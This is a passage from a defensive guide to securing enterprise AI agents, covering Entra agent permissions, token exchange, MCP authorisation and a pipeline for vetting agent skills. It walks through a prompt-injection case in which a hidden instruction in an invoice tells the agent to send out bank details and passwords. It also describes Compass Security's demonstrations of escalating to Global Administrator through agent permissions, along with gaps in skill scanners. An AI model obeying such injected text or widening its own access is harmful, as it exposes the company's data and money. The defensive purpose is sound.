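The same design lets an administrator stop all of a blueprint's agents at once by disabling the blueprint. *Entra Agent IDs* (Bertram, 2026) recommends one blueprint for each trust boundary, meaning each group of agents that a company would be willing to expose together. The three expense agents could reasonably share a blueprint, but a payroll agent should have its own.

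### What an auditor can check

An auditor can judge most of a registration from the directory, the logs and a few conversations. In a sound one:

- A request in the document store's log leads to one agent's ID. It does not stop at an employee, a shared project identity or a program that hosts several agents.
- The blueprint has no client secret, and its remaining credentials match those that the hosting software uses.
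- The company can list everyone who is able to change the blueprint, including its owners, both administrator roles and any program with the two permissions above. Each has a current reason for that access.
- The sponsor can explain what the agent does and show how to disable it.
- For a sponsor who left recently, the directory names a successor who knows about the agent.
- Disabling one agent in a trial stops that agent while the others under its blueprint continue to work.
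- Someone has reviewed the blueprints that ordinary users have created since November 2026 and has deliberately chosen whether to leave that option on.
- The agents in the sign-in log and in device scans also appear in the inventory, and no agent user remains without its agent.

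## Setting what the agent may reach

Registration gives an agent a name in the directory. Users and administrators grant the permissions that determine what the agent can open or change.

### Delegated and application permissions

A delegated permission lets an agent act for a signed-in user and never gives it more access than that user has. In Microsoft's example, Alice consents to an agent that schedules her meetings, and the agent can then manage her calendar but nobody else's. An application permission lets an agent act in its own name with no user present. An agent that draws up organisation charts might need one to read every employee's profile. Users can consent to many delegated permissions themselves unless their organisation forbids it, but Microsoft lets only administrators consent to application permissions.

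Three sets determine what an agent can do. Each contains pairs of an action and its target, such as reading a particular mailbox.

- *U* is everything the user may do.
- *G* is everything that people have granted to the agent.
- *B* is everything that the platform blocks for all agents.

The agent's effective permissions, *E*, are then:

```
Acting for a user:        E = (U ∩ G) \ B
Acting in its own name:   E = G \ B
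```

The sign ∩ keeps only what both sets contain, and \ removes whatever is in the set after it. When an agent acts for a user, an overly broad grant does limited damage because the agent still can't exceed the user's access. An agent acting in its own name has no such limit, so it can use everything in *G* that the platform does not block.

An agent can receive permissions directly, through a group or role, or from its blueprint, the template it shares with similar agents. These grants add up, so if an administrator gives an agent access to one folder but leaves an old grant to the whole store in place, the agent can still read the whole store.

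Inherited permissions are easy to overlook because, as Compass Security found, they do not appear when someone inspects the agent identity. An administrator has to check both what the blueprint lets its agents inherit and what the company has granted to the blueprint's entry in the company's directory. A blueprint can pass on all the permissions granted for a service or only those on a list, and Microsoft recommends starting with a list of the essential ones.

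### One mailbox, twelve or 5,000

Suppose a firm has 5,000 staff, each with a mailbox, and uses an agent to find invoices in email and enter them in the accounting system. Maria is one of twelve people on the finance team. Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use Microsoft 365, has a permission for reading mail called `Mail.Read`. The delegated form lets the agent read only the mailbox of the user it acts for, such as Maria, while the application form lets it read all 5,000 mailboxes unless an administrator restricts its access.

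| Grant | Effective permission | Mailboxes the agent can read |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated, with Maria signed in | Maria's own mail | 1 |
| Application, organisation-wide | Everyone's mail | 5,000 |
| Application, restricted to finance | The finance team's mail | 12 |

An attacker emails Maria an invoice containing a hidden instruction for the agent to search for bank details and passwords and send them to an outside address. If the agent obeys under the delegated grant, it can leak anything in Maria's mailbox, including her correspondence with suppliers. Under the organisation-wide grant, the same email could expose personnel complaints, legal advice and the directors' messages. It could also expose password-reset links, which the attacker could use to take over accounts in other systems.

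The restricted grant exposes 0.24% of the firm's mailboxes, but these may be the ones an invoice fraudster most wants to read, so the number of mailboxes is only a rough guide to the harm. In all three cases, the agent also needs a way to send the data out, such as permission to send email or access to the web. `Mail.Read` does not provide one, but the agent may have one for another task.

Delegated access looks much safer here, and Compass Security recommends it over application permissions where possible. But it is less practical for invoices that arrive in the mailboxes of Maria's colleagues, who may be on holiday or have never used the agent. A firm that wants the agent to process those invoices overnight has a good reason to let it act in its own name, restricted to the twelve mailboxes.

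Exchange, Microsoft's email system, has its own roles that can restrict a program to a group of mailboxes. The administrator must also withdraw any organisation-wide `Mail.Read` grant, because the narrower role doesn't override it and the agent could still read every mailbox. To test the restriction, the administrator can have the agent request a message from the mailbox of someone outside the finance team and check that Exchange denies access.

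Delegated access can also create a large exposure if many people use the agent. Even if all 5,000 staff use it, an attacker who deceives the agent in one session exposes only one mailbox. But the software that hosts the agent may hold tokens for everyone with an active session, and an attacker who broke into the host could use them all.

### What Entra refuses to grant

The platform's blocks, *B*, would not protect the firm from the 5,000-mailbox mistake. Microsoft publishes a list of 59 Graph permissions that it blocks for agents. The list includes permissions to read all files and all chats, but `Mail.Read` is not on it.

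Entra also does not allow an agent to be a Global Administrator, a Privileged Role Administrator or a User Administrator, or to hold a role that the company has defined itself. An agent cannot join a group that gives its members administrator roles, either.

Microsoft says that agents can hold only "lower privileged roles", but its list of more than 80 permitted roles includes the administrators of Exchange, SharePoint and Teams. An invoice agent with the Exchange role would have far more control over the firm's email than it needs. Compass Security singles out another permitted role, Windows 365 Administrator, because it can manage security groups, and access to other systems may depend on those groups.

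The AI Administrator role deserves particular care because agents may hold it and it gives control over blueprints. *Permission update for the AI Administrator role in Entra ID* (Asböck, 2026) reports that Microsoft now also lets people with this role consent to delegated permissions for applications and agents. An agent with the role might therefore be able to widen its own access, though Compass Security did not report trying this.

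Compass Security also tested the blocks on permissions. It tried to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 services to agent identities, and Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most of the permissions it allowed may be harmless in ordinary use, so the 9% that it blocked is not a measure of how safe the system is. But Compass Security judged six of the allowed application permissions to be dangerous:

| What an agent could change | Permissions |
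|---|---|
| Administrator roles | `RoleEligibilitySchedule.ReadWrite.Directory` and `RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory` |
| Access to groups | `PrivilegedEligibilitySchedule.ReadWrite.AzureADGroup`, `PrivilegedAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.AzureADGroup` and `PrivilegedAccess.ReadWrite.AzureADGroup` |
| Application accounts | `Application.ReadUpdate.All` |

Some of these have nearly the same effect as permissions that Entra blocks. For example, Entra blocks `Application.ReadWrite.All`, which gives control of every application account in the directory, but allows `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, which is enough to add a credential to an existing application. An attacker who does this can sign in as that application. Entra blocks permissions by name, so the same action can remain in *G* under another name.

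In one demonstration, Compass Security started with the account of someone who owned a blueprint but had no administrator role. It added a secret to the blueprint and used that secret to sign in as an agent that held `RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory`. As the agent, it then made the owner a Global Administrator, a role the agent itself could not have held. Entra completed the request within about a second.

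A second demonstration relied on an administrator's mistake. The attacker built a blueprint in another organisation and sent the administrator a link requesting consent. Once the administrator agreed, the attacker created an agent in the victim's directory, and the agent inherited the `Application.ReadUpdate.All` permission. The attacker used that permission to add a credential to one of the victim's existing applications.

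This attack is now slightly harder because blueprints no longer automatically get the right to create agents. Nair warns that those relying on the old arrangement may get errors until an administrator grants the right. But an attacker may still be able to include it among the permissions in the consent request.

The list of blocked permissions has been more stable. Microsoft kept the same 59 entries, which include none of the six dangerous permissions, when it revised the preview version of its documentation. On 5 November, Bertram still described the limits on permissions as partial, but relied on earlier public research. Microsoft says the list will change, so a company should try to assign the six permissions in a test tenant before relying on the blocks. Compass Security's free tool EntraFalcon can find agents that already hold risky permissions, including inherited ones.

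These limits also do not cover the separate roles that Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, has for servers, databases and storage. Compass Security found no restriction on which of these roles an agent could hold, and could even make an agent an Owner, with full control of the resources concerned. Microsoft advises assigning a role for one resource only, such as permission to read a single key vault.

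### Passing a user's authority between services

An agent's request often passes through several services. The invoice agent might call an approvals service, which then looks up a purchase order in the accounting system. Passing Maria's token along would be simplest, but the request would then reach the accounting system under Maria's name alone. Any service in the chain could also keep her token and use it elsewhere.

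Token exchange avoids both problems. RFC 8693, an internet standard published in 2020, defines it as an extension of OAuth 2.0. It works as follows:

1. The agent sends the token server two tokens, one that represents Maria and one that represents the agent, and names the service it wants to call.
2. The token server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maria there.
3. If so, the server issues a new token that names both of them and is valid only for that service. It can also shorten the list of permissions.
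4. The service checks the new token before it answers.

The approvals service can repeat the exchange before it calls the accounting system. A simplified version of the resulting token might contain this:

```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "scope": "purchase-orders.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "approvals-service",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field names the user, `aud` names the service that may accept the token, and `scope` lists what the token permits. The outer `act` field names the service making the current request, and the nested `act` field names the agent that made the previous one. An investigator can therefore trace the request from the accounting system back to the agent and then to Maria.

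Under the standard, the accounting system may base its access decision on the user and the current caller, but must treat the earlier callers in this record as information only. It should not refuse a request just because the invoice agent appears further back in the chain. A company that wants such a rule has to apply it when the token server issues the token.

If the token server narrows the permissions at every exchange, the authority left after *n* steps is at most U ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ, where *U* is what the user may do and each *G* is what one agent or service in the chain may do for the user. The standard does not guarantee this narrowing, because it leaves the policy to the token server. It also permits tokens that omit the actor, which make the agent's request look like Maria's own.

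The limit no longer applies if a service in the chain switches to its own application permission. Suppose the approvals service can read the whole accounting system in its own name. Unless it checks what Maria may see, it could give the agent records that she has no right to open. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad access uses that access on behalf of someone with less.

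A company can set an agent's access separately for each tool. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, describes an agent on Google's platform that uses the employee's authority for one query and its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A separate program, rather than the agent, sends email after someone has approved it.

### Permissions for MCP servers

Many agents reach company data through MCP servers. Dhamsania (2026) recounts in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that the protocol had no authorisation rules when it launched in November 2024. Its maintainers added an OAuth-based framework in March 2025 and have changed it in each of the three versions since.

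Under the current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from July 2026, a protected MCP server accepts requests that carry a valid token. An authorisation server issues the tokens, and it may be part of the same system or separate (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The company's existing sign-in service can fill this role.

The most important rule is probably the one on which servers may accept a token. According to the security company Descope, an MCP server must reject any token that the authorisation server did not issue specifically for it. The maintainers introduced this restriction in June 2025 to stop a malicious server from obtaining tokens meant for other services. The July 2026 version adds a similar rule for clients, the programs that connect agents to MCP servers. Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids clients from using credentials from one authorisation server with another.

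A server can follow the Model Context Protocol and still have no access control. The protocol's *Authorization* (2025), part of the November 2025 version, made authorisation optional and excluded from its rules servers that run as local programs on the user's computer, which normally take their credentials from that computer. Dhamsania warns that servers built in the protocol's first year may still rely on assumptions that later versions have dropped. A company should therefore test each server with no token, an expired token and a token for another service, and connect it to agents only if it rejects all three requests.

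The Model Context Protocol also recommends that clients request few permissions at first and more when a task needs them. A server can state which permissions a request requires. If it doesn't, the client should ask for every permission on the server's published list, which the server's developer is supposed to keep short. If the developer lists every permission, including deletion, the client will then ask for them all. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that agents that keep working long after the user has left also need a way to renew expired tokens. The renewal token is then another credential to protect.

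#### Central control by the employer

Under the ordinary MCP rules, each employee approves each server separately. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, explains that this leaves security teams without a consistent policy and lets employees connect personal accounts to work tools by mistake. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* adds that people who are constantly asked for consent may give it blindly.

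An extension to the protocol, stable since June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service through which staff sign in. When Maria signs in to her AI application, it requests a signed statement from the provider that she may use a particular MCP server. The provider checks her groups, her role and the company's access rules. If these allow access, the provider issues the statement, and the application exchanges it for an access token from the MCP server's authorisation server without Maria seeing a consent screen.

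Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. At launch, the extension also worked with Claude, Visual Studio Code (a code editor), and servers from companies including Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear. Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, has since added support for the signed statement.

Central control gives administrators one place to remove a server and one record of who could use it. It also means their mistakes affect more people. An administrator who approves a server for the wrong group connects everyone in it, and none of them sees a consent screen that might have led them to question the connection. The provider's approval also does not establish that a particular use of the server is sensible.

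### Conditions, time limits and human approval

Administrators can limit when an agent may use a permission through conditional access, a set of rules that Entra applies when an account asks for a token. The rules can block all agents, allow only certain ones, or block those that Microsoft's monitoring flags as high-risk. Microsoft provides a ready-made policy for blocking high-risk agents. Administrators can simulate a policy before they turn it on, which is worthwhile because blocking all agents could stop a good deal of ordinary work.

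According to Bertram, conditional access for agents requires one of Microsoft's more expensive licences, and the risk detection was still in preview in November. Compass Security did not test either. A token that Entra has already issued may also keep working until it expires. The agent token in Compass Security's first demonstration lasted ten minutes, which is long enough for an agent to read many emails.

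Time limits shorten the period in which an attacker can use a permission. If the invoice agent needs the finance team's mail only for a half-hour nightly run, granting access for just that half hour prevents an attacker from using it during the rest of the day. This helps less against a hostile invoice, because the agent reads the invoice while it has access.

Microsoft has recently added several controls of this kind to Entra. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced that Privileged Identity Management, its system for temporary administrator access, would cover AI agents and the roles that a company defines within its own applications. According to Microsoft's December update (2026), administrators can grant these application roles for a limited time instead of permanently. Both features are in preview.

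A more ambitious feature, Dynamic Permissions, is also in preview. *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) describes the intended design, in which an agent starts with few or no permissions, receives those it needs for one approved task, and loses them when the task ends. Company-wide rules can stop the agent from gaining access that its user lacks, and a person may have to approve actions with serious effects.

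Bradley found much less than this in a test tenant on 17 November. The new pages could look for excessive permissions and let administrators list roles that one account must not hold together, such as creating invoices and approving payments. The feature did not work with many kinds of resource, and some applications showed only "Unable to check". Bradley expected "a complete lack of uptake" for now.

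Separating roles also works less well for agents than for people. If one agent enters an invoice and another approves the payment, neither can commit fraud alone. But both may read the same invoice, and hidden text that deceives the first could also deceive the second.

That is a good reason to have a person approve the most serious actions. The approver needs to see the payee, account number and amount from the request itself, not just the agent's summary, because a deceived agent may describe a fraudulent payment as routine. Approval requests should also be rare enough that people keep reading them. A firm might let the agent enter invoices freely but require approval for a large payment or for any change to a supplier's bank account.

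### When a deceived agent stays within its permissions

Even with all of these controls, an agent with a genuine identity, a valid token and the right permission can still do the wrong thing. *Agent Identity Is Not Agent Authorization*, an article from the software company Permit.io, gives the example of a scheduling agent with permission to read calendars. That permission lets the agent summarize the day's meetings, but it may also let it copy every executive's calendar to an outside address.

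The objection is stronger for agents than for ordinary programs. An ordinary invoice program reads the fields its developer chose, and text in an invoice cannot normally give it a new task. If an agent reads the invoices, a stranger who can send one can use prompt injection to try to redirect the access the company has granted the agent.

Dhamsania reports that Unit 42 connected an agent to five MCP servers and that 78.3% of attacks succeeded. Dhamsania does not say which agent Unit 42 attacked, how many attempts it made or what access the agent had, so the figure is poor evidence about any particular company's risk. The mechanism is still plausible, because if the agent trusts the output of one compromised server, instructions in that output can lead it to misuse the others.

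Permit.io authorises each action separately. Every call the agent makes to a tool passes through a gateway. The gateway checks the token, then collects other facts about the call, such as who delegated the task, what the task was, which tool and data are involved, and whether there are signs of unusual behaviour. A policy engine checks these facts against its rules and allows the call, refuses it or pauses it for a person to approve. The gateway records the decision and the reason for it.

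In the mailbox example, the gateway would let the agent read the finance team's messages and enter an invoice. It could refuse to send a message to an address not on the supplier list, even if the agent had permission to send email. This rule is fairly robust because it would stop the attacker's upload by email without having to detect the hidden instruction. However, the upload might bypass the gateway, for example through a command run on the agent's own machine.

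Rules that depend on the purpose of a task are harder to enforce because someone has to record the purpose in a form that software can compare with each action. If the agent writes that record after reading the hostile invoice, the attacker may have influenced both the action and the record. The purpose should therefore come from the user's request or a fixed job description, before the agent reads any outside material.

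Even a good rule may not detect the attack. Suppose the fraudulent invoice contains the attacker's bank account number under a real supplier's name. The agent would read the invoice and enter its details, as it should. A gateway could catch the fraud only by comparing the account number with a trusted record of the supplier's account, an ordinary accounting check that would be just as useful without an agent.

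The gateway has drawbacks. Staff have to write rules for each tool and update them as the work changes. Every action is delayed while the gateway checks it, and if the gateway fails, either the agent stops or its actions go unchecked. Strict rules will also block some legitimate work. Permit.io, which sells part of this system, recommends the approach even for small deployments, starting with a rule that blocks everything except a few tools known to be safe. Its article includes hypothetical examples but no measurements of how many harmful actions the checks stop, how many useful ones they block or how much delay they add.

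A company can measure these things on its own agent before it relies on the gateway. It could plant hidden instructions in some test invoices, mix those with ordinary ones, and run the full set with and without the gateway. The difference in leaked messages and fraudulent payments would show what the extra checks achieve, and the number of ordinary invoices that fail would show part of the disruption they cause.

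## Reviewing a submitted skill

A vetting pipeline checks a skill before an agent loads it, unlike a gateway, which checks what the agent does afterward. *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes the pipeline NVIDIA runs for the skills it publishes. Each stage checks one thing and produces one piece of evidence, so a reviewer does not have to rely on the skill author's claims.

The following pipeline combines NVIDIA's stages with Anthropic's guidance for administrators and adds a procedure for exceptions.

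| Stage | Question | Evidence | Who can stop the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Who needs the skill, and who will look after it? | Request form with a named owner | Registry administrator |
| Risk tier | How much harm could it do? | List of risk signs and the chosen tier | Security team |
| Automated scan | Do the files contain signs of an attack or a careless mistake? | Scan report | The scanner, on a serious finding |
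| Isolated trial | What does the skill do when it runs? | Log of files, commands and network traffic | Security tester |
| Usefulness test | Does the agent work better with it? | Scores with and without the skill | Head of the team that would use it |
| Human review | Are the instructions right for this organisation? | Reviewer's notes and requested fixes | Any reviewer |
| Decision | Which agents may load which version? | Entry in the skill registry | Approver |
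| Exception | May anyone use a skill that failed a check? | Reason, limits and end date | Senior security manager |

After any fix, the skill goes back to the automated scan, because the change may have introduced a new fault.

### The request and its owner

Suppose that Maria, from the finance team, has written a skill for her firm's invoice agent. It compares suppliers' invoices with the firm's purchase orders:

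```
---
name: invoice-matcher
description: Helps with invoices.
---

# Invoice matcher

1. Save the invoice's details to invoice.json.
2. Run scripts/match.py to find the matching purchase order.
3. If no order matches exactly, use the closest one.
4. Mark the invoice as ready to pay.
```

The script looks up exchange rates at `rates.example.com` when an invoice is in a foreign currency.

Maria's request lists the agent that will use the skill, the data it needs and the web address it contacts. It names the head of accounts payable as owner, so someone will still be responsible for the skill if Maria changes jobs. The administrator returns any request without an owner.

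The administrator also checks whether the firm already has a similar skill. NVIDIA automates this step with software that compares the meaning of a new skill with that of skills in its catalogue. According to NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication*, the result is only advisory, so an overlap does not block publication.

### Choosing a risk tier

Anthropic lists seven signs of risk and rates each as a high or medium concern. Maria's skill has four of them.

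| Sign of risk | Concern | In the invoice matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts in the folder | High | `match.py` |
| Instructions to ignore safety rules, hide actions or change behaviour in certain conditions | High | None |
| References to MCP tools | High | None |
| Web addresses or network requests | High | `rates.example.com` |
| Passwords or keys in the files | High | None |
| Access to files outside the folder | Medium | Purchase orders |
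| Instructions to run commands or use other tools | Medium | Runs the script |

Anthropic does not explain how to combine these ratings. If one high rating put a skill in the top tier, every skill with a script would be there, even one that only reformats dates. Maria's firm could instead use three tiers. The low tier would hold skills with no scripts, tools or outside addresses, and the medium tier would hold skills with any of these. The high tier would hold those that also handle money, personal data or credentials, as the invoice matcher does.

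A skill's risk tier determines how much review it gets. A low-risk skill might need only a scan and one reviewer, while a high-risk skill goes through every stage and needs two reviewers. The security team can also refuse a skill at this point if its purpose does not justify the access it needs.

Step 4 is the most consequential part of Maria's skill because it has the agent change an invoice's payment status. A keyword search for the seven signs could easily miss this step, since it mentions no tool, file or command.

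### Scanning the files

An automated scan checks a skill for known signs of an attack or a mistake without running it. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, checks for ordinary software problems such as dangerous code and vulnerable packages. According to NVIDIA's description of verified skills, it also checks for hidden instructions, requests for excessive access, and differences between a skill's stated purpose and its contents. SkillSpector runs in the first of three tiers in a larger program, SkillEvaluator. That tier also checks the skill's format, its licence and whether its files contain personal data. A high-severity finding can block publication.

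A scanner might report two findings on Maria's skill: a high-severity one, that the script reads a file and contacts an outside address, and a medium one, that SKILL.md does not declare this network access. The high-severity finding could indicate data theft or an ordinary currency conversion, so the firm holds the skill until the trial run shows which. NVIDIA's release checklist requires authors to resolve critical and high findings and to review medium ones.

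#### Claude Enterprise

Anthropic scans third-party skills and plugins for customers on its Claude Enterprise plan when someone uploads or edits them. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes three results, which usually arrive within one or two minutes:

- **Pass:** The skill installs normally.
- **Warn:** Claude could not fully verify the skill. Users can still run it after acknowledging a caution banner.
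- **Fail:** The scan detected malicious content, and the skill stays blocked.

Anthropic also blocks a skill while its scan is unfinished.

An organisation owner, or someone whose role allows them to manage its libraries, can override a warning or failure by selecting "Allow anyway". The override applies only to that version of the skill, and Anthropic scans each new version. Anthropic is still rolling out this option.

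A person with the right role can use the override on a skill they uploaded themselves, so a company that wants a second opinion has to require one in its own rules. The override also removes the banner for everyone with access to the skill, so colleagues will not see that the scan raised a concern.

Since 2 October 2026, scanning has been on by default for Enterprise organisations that had not already chosen a setting. It leaves out:

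- skills and plugins that the organisation already had when scanning began;
- skills that users create with Claude;
- skills that arrive through a connected MCP server, and MCP servers themselves;
- skills that developers upload through Anthropic's programming interface;
- organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have a zero-data-retention arrangement or use the configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

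A company with many older skills could therefore turn on scanning and still leave most of them unchecked. Anthropic also warns that the scan looks only for malicious skills, so one with honest mistakes, such as Maria's, could pass with none of them caught.

#### ClawHub and skills.sh

ClawHub now combines SkillSpector with A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, and its own system, ClawScan. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawScan checks whether a skill's name, summary, requested access and contents are consistent with one another. It also uses the other two scanners' findings, so their agreement with ClawScan's verdict is not independent confirmation.

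ClawHub separates how powerful a skill is from what a user should do about it. A skill that publishes posts from someone's account may have a medium risk level and the status "Review", even if its behaviour matches its description.

The hub's checks have changed within a year. In February, ClawHub automatically approved any skill that VirusTotal rated benign, added a warning to suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). OpenClaw later listed VirusTotal beside the other scanners, but its current list omits it. A company that accepts a hub's approval as evidence should therefore record the date and which scanners ran.

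Three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, separately audit skills on skills.sh. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the hub hides skills flagged as malicious from its search results and leaderboard, and warns anyone who opens such a skill's page directly. Yang and colleagues found no scanner on two other hubs, SkillsMP and skills.rest.

| Service | What stops a skill | What leaves it available |
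|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's catalogue | A high-severity finding or a failed live evaluation | Overlap with another skill |
| Claude Enterprise | A failed or unfinished scan, unless someone with the right role allows the failed version | A warning |
| ClawHub | A malicious verdict or a moderation hold | "Review" or "Warn" status |
| skills.sh | No automatic block described | A malicious flag, with a warning and no search listing |

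When ClawHub blocks a skill, the publisher can download the scan results, fix the skill and upload it under a new version number. Moderators can also lift a hold after confirming a false alarm, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. A company needs a similar process for its own staff, since honest authors who cannot find out why a skill failed may stop submitting skills.

### Running the skill in isolation

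Next, a tester runs the skill in an isolated environment, such as a container or spare virtual machine, with no access to real company data. For Maria's skill, the tester creates a fake supplier, a fake bank account and several purchase orders, then records every file the agent opens and everything it tries to send.

The record shows that `match.py` sends the whole invoice, including the supplier's name and bank details, to the exchange-rate service. The service needs only the currency and the date. Maria sent the complete file because that took less code. The tester asks her to send only those two items, then runs the corrected script and checks the traffic again.

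This trial settles the scanner's high-severity finding because it gives the firm evidence that the outside address serves a legitimate purpose and that the new script sends no confidential data in the cases tested. The service could still return something different later. A malicious skill may also stay dormant during a short trial, so the tester should read the script for conditions that would activate it, such as a certain date or file, and try to trigger them.

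The testing software needs protection as well. NVIDIA's *Tier 3* advises running untrusted skills in Docker, which runs software in containers, or in another isolated environment instead of directly on the tester's computer. SkillEvaluator also stops the run if a skill's settings would replace the tester's credentials or redirect them to another address.

### Testing whether the skill helps

A skill can pass all the security checks and still be useless, because an agent that completes a task with the skill might have completed it without the skill. NVIDIA's third tier therefore runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without the skill installed, keeping the model, inputs and grading the same. Apart from chance variation between runs, the difference in scores measures what the skill contributes.

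NVIDIA tested more than 300 of its own skills in this way with Codex and Claude Code, 85% of them with only one attempt per task. The average score for correct answers rose from 46 to 87 out of 100. These skills explain how to use NVIDIA's own products, which a general model may know little about. The result is good evidence that specialised instructions can help, but it doesn't reliably predict how much skills would help with more familiar work.

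*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of work, using 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software. People chose suitable skills for each task, and these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

NVIDIA's documents differ on what a company should do with such a result. The release gate treats a skill that does not improve the agent's performance as not ready. The evaluation guide requires every dimension to pass for at least one supported agent and uses the measured change only for diagnosis. Under that rule, a skill could pass even if the agent did just as well without it. A company should require an improvement unless the skill has another stated purpose, such as making reports follow a house style.

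#### How a harmless skill makes an agent worse

In the SkillsBench tests, agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four fewer successes in 54 runs, so chance may explain some of these cases. Li and colleagues examined what the agents did and found a plausible cause. Some skills prescribed one heavy procedure without saying when to use something simpler, and the agent abandoned a method that would have worked.

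Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about the causes in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*. They compared runs of the same task with a skill, without one, or with a similar skill, then inspected cases where a particular skill seemed to do harm. They confirmed 125 failures and 182 cases where the agent succeeded but used far more time or text. Because they looked specifically for such cases, these figures do not show how often skills cause problems.

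In 86 of the 125 failures, a skill that looked suitable led the agent to implement something incorrectly or leave it out. Irrelevant skills caused few of the failures. Most of the wasteful cases came from unnecessary steps, and 67 of the 182 involved excessive checking. A skill's author may add a long checklist to be careful, and the agent then carries out every item even for a trivial request.

Maria's skill has a fault of this kind. The firm runs it on 40 test invoices, ten of which have no matching purchase order and should go to a person.

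| Test invoices | Correct without the skill | Correct with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with a matching order | 21 | 29 |
| 10 with no matching order | 9 | 2 |
| All 40 | 30 | 31 |

The total improves slightly, but the agent now approves eight invoices for things nobody ordered, up from one. Step 3 causes this by making the agent choose the closest order. A firm that looked only at the total would have approved a skill that helps fraudsters. Maria changes the step so that the agent stops and asks a person, and in the next test it handles 39 of the 40 invoices correctly.

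Some staff will ask an agent to write a skill for them. Li and colleagues tested this with three combinations of model and agent software, and the agents did 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points worse with their own skills than with none. Some of that loss came from the effort of writing the skills or from failing to find them later, so it does not measure the quality of the text alone. Agent-written skills still need the usefulness test at least as much as other skills. Claude Enterprise does not scan skills that users create with Claude.

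#### When a skill loads at the wrong time

An agent may load a skill for an unrelated request or fail to load it when it would help. Anthropic cites a skill that loads whenever someone mentions a spreadsheet, even if they only want to discuss the data. It asks authors for three to five test queries per skill, including requests that should trigger it, requests that should not, and unclear ones.

For the invoice matcher, the firm uses five:

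| Request | Should the skill load? | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Match this invoice to its purchase order." | Yes | Yes |
| "Did we order what this supplier is charging for?" | Yes | Yes |
| "Write a reminder to a customer who has not paid us." | No | Yes |
| "Explain what an invoice is." | No | No |
| "Check this invoice." | Only if it came from a supplier | Yes, for any invoice |

The description, "Helps with invoices", is too broad. Maria replaces it with one that covers only matching suppliers' invoices to purchase orders and excludes invoices the firm sends to customers.

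Five queries will expose an obvious problem but will probably miss an occasional one. If a skill wrongly loads for one in ten unrelated requests, a test with two unrelated requests has an 81% chance of missing the fault. A company should write more cases for a skill many people will use, and run them on each model it uses. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that the models best at using relevant skills were not necessarily the best at ignoring irrelevant ones.

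Other installed skills also affect whether a model loads the right one. *Skill-Use* tested models with between one and 30 installed skills and found that correct choices fell most between one and ten. In most failures with the larger collections, the model loaded no skill at all. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) found the same pattern, and hiding the descriptions of irrelevant skills largely restored the loading of relevant ones.

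Adding skills to a collection can sharply lower an agent's pass rate. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) reviews an experiment that started with 38 task-model pairs in which every skill helped. When the experimenters enlarged the collection to 202 skills, the pass rate fell by 21 percentage points. Because they had chosen cases where skills worked well, the drop might be smaller for a typical collection.

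A test that supplies only the right skill will therefore overstate the benefit. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing each task with no skill, with a hand-picked skill and with a whole library from which the agent must choose. The team has not yet published results, but a company can use the same design. For the invoice matcher, the third test would include every skill the finance team's agent already has. It should also repeat some tasks meant for the older skills, in case the new skill's description leads the agent to choose it instead.

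### Review by someone other than the author

Anthropic says that authors should not review their own skills. Its checklist for a reviewer has eight steps:

1. Read everything in the folder, including scripts and reference files.
2. Run the scripts in isolation and compare what they do with the stated purpose.
3. Look for instructions to ignore safety rules, hide actions or behave differently for certain inputs.
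4. Look for network requests in both the scripts and the text.
5. Check that the files contain no passwords or keys.
6. List the commands and tools the skill uses, and consider what they could do together.
7. Check where each web address leads.
8. Look for ways to take data out, including through the agent's own replies.

Earlier stages have already supplied evidence for many of these steps, but the reviewer should still read the whole skill, because a report can leave out whatever its software did not recognise. Step 6 is particularly useful for finding dangerous combinations. Reading a file and contacting a website may each be reasonable, but together they allow a skill to send the file to that website.

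A security engineer and the financial controller review the invoice matcher. The engineer finds nothing new. The controller sees that step 4 marks every matched invoice as ready to pay, although company policy requires a second person to approve any payment above €10,000. This did not show up in the usefulness test because all the test invoices were for smaller amounts. Maria changes the step so that the agent sends matched invoices to an approver.

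No general-purpose scanner could have included this rule. Expert reviewers can also test a skill on realistic work, as *MedSkillAudit* (2026) did with 75 skills for medical research. Two experts independently ran representative tasks with each skill, scored its quality from 0 to 100, chose one of four release decisions and marked whether its failures posed a serious risk. The separate risk mark is worth copying, because a skill may produce good work most of the time but fail dangerously in a few cases.

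### Recording the decision

NVIDIA gives each skill a skill card, a short document covering its purpose, owner, licence, requirements, outputs, version and known risks. NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* asks authors to describe risks precisely enough for someone to act on them. "The skill uses APIs" is too vague. For Maria's skill, it would be better to say that it sends a currency and a date to `rates.example.com` and must not send suppliers' names or bank details.

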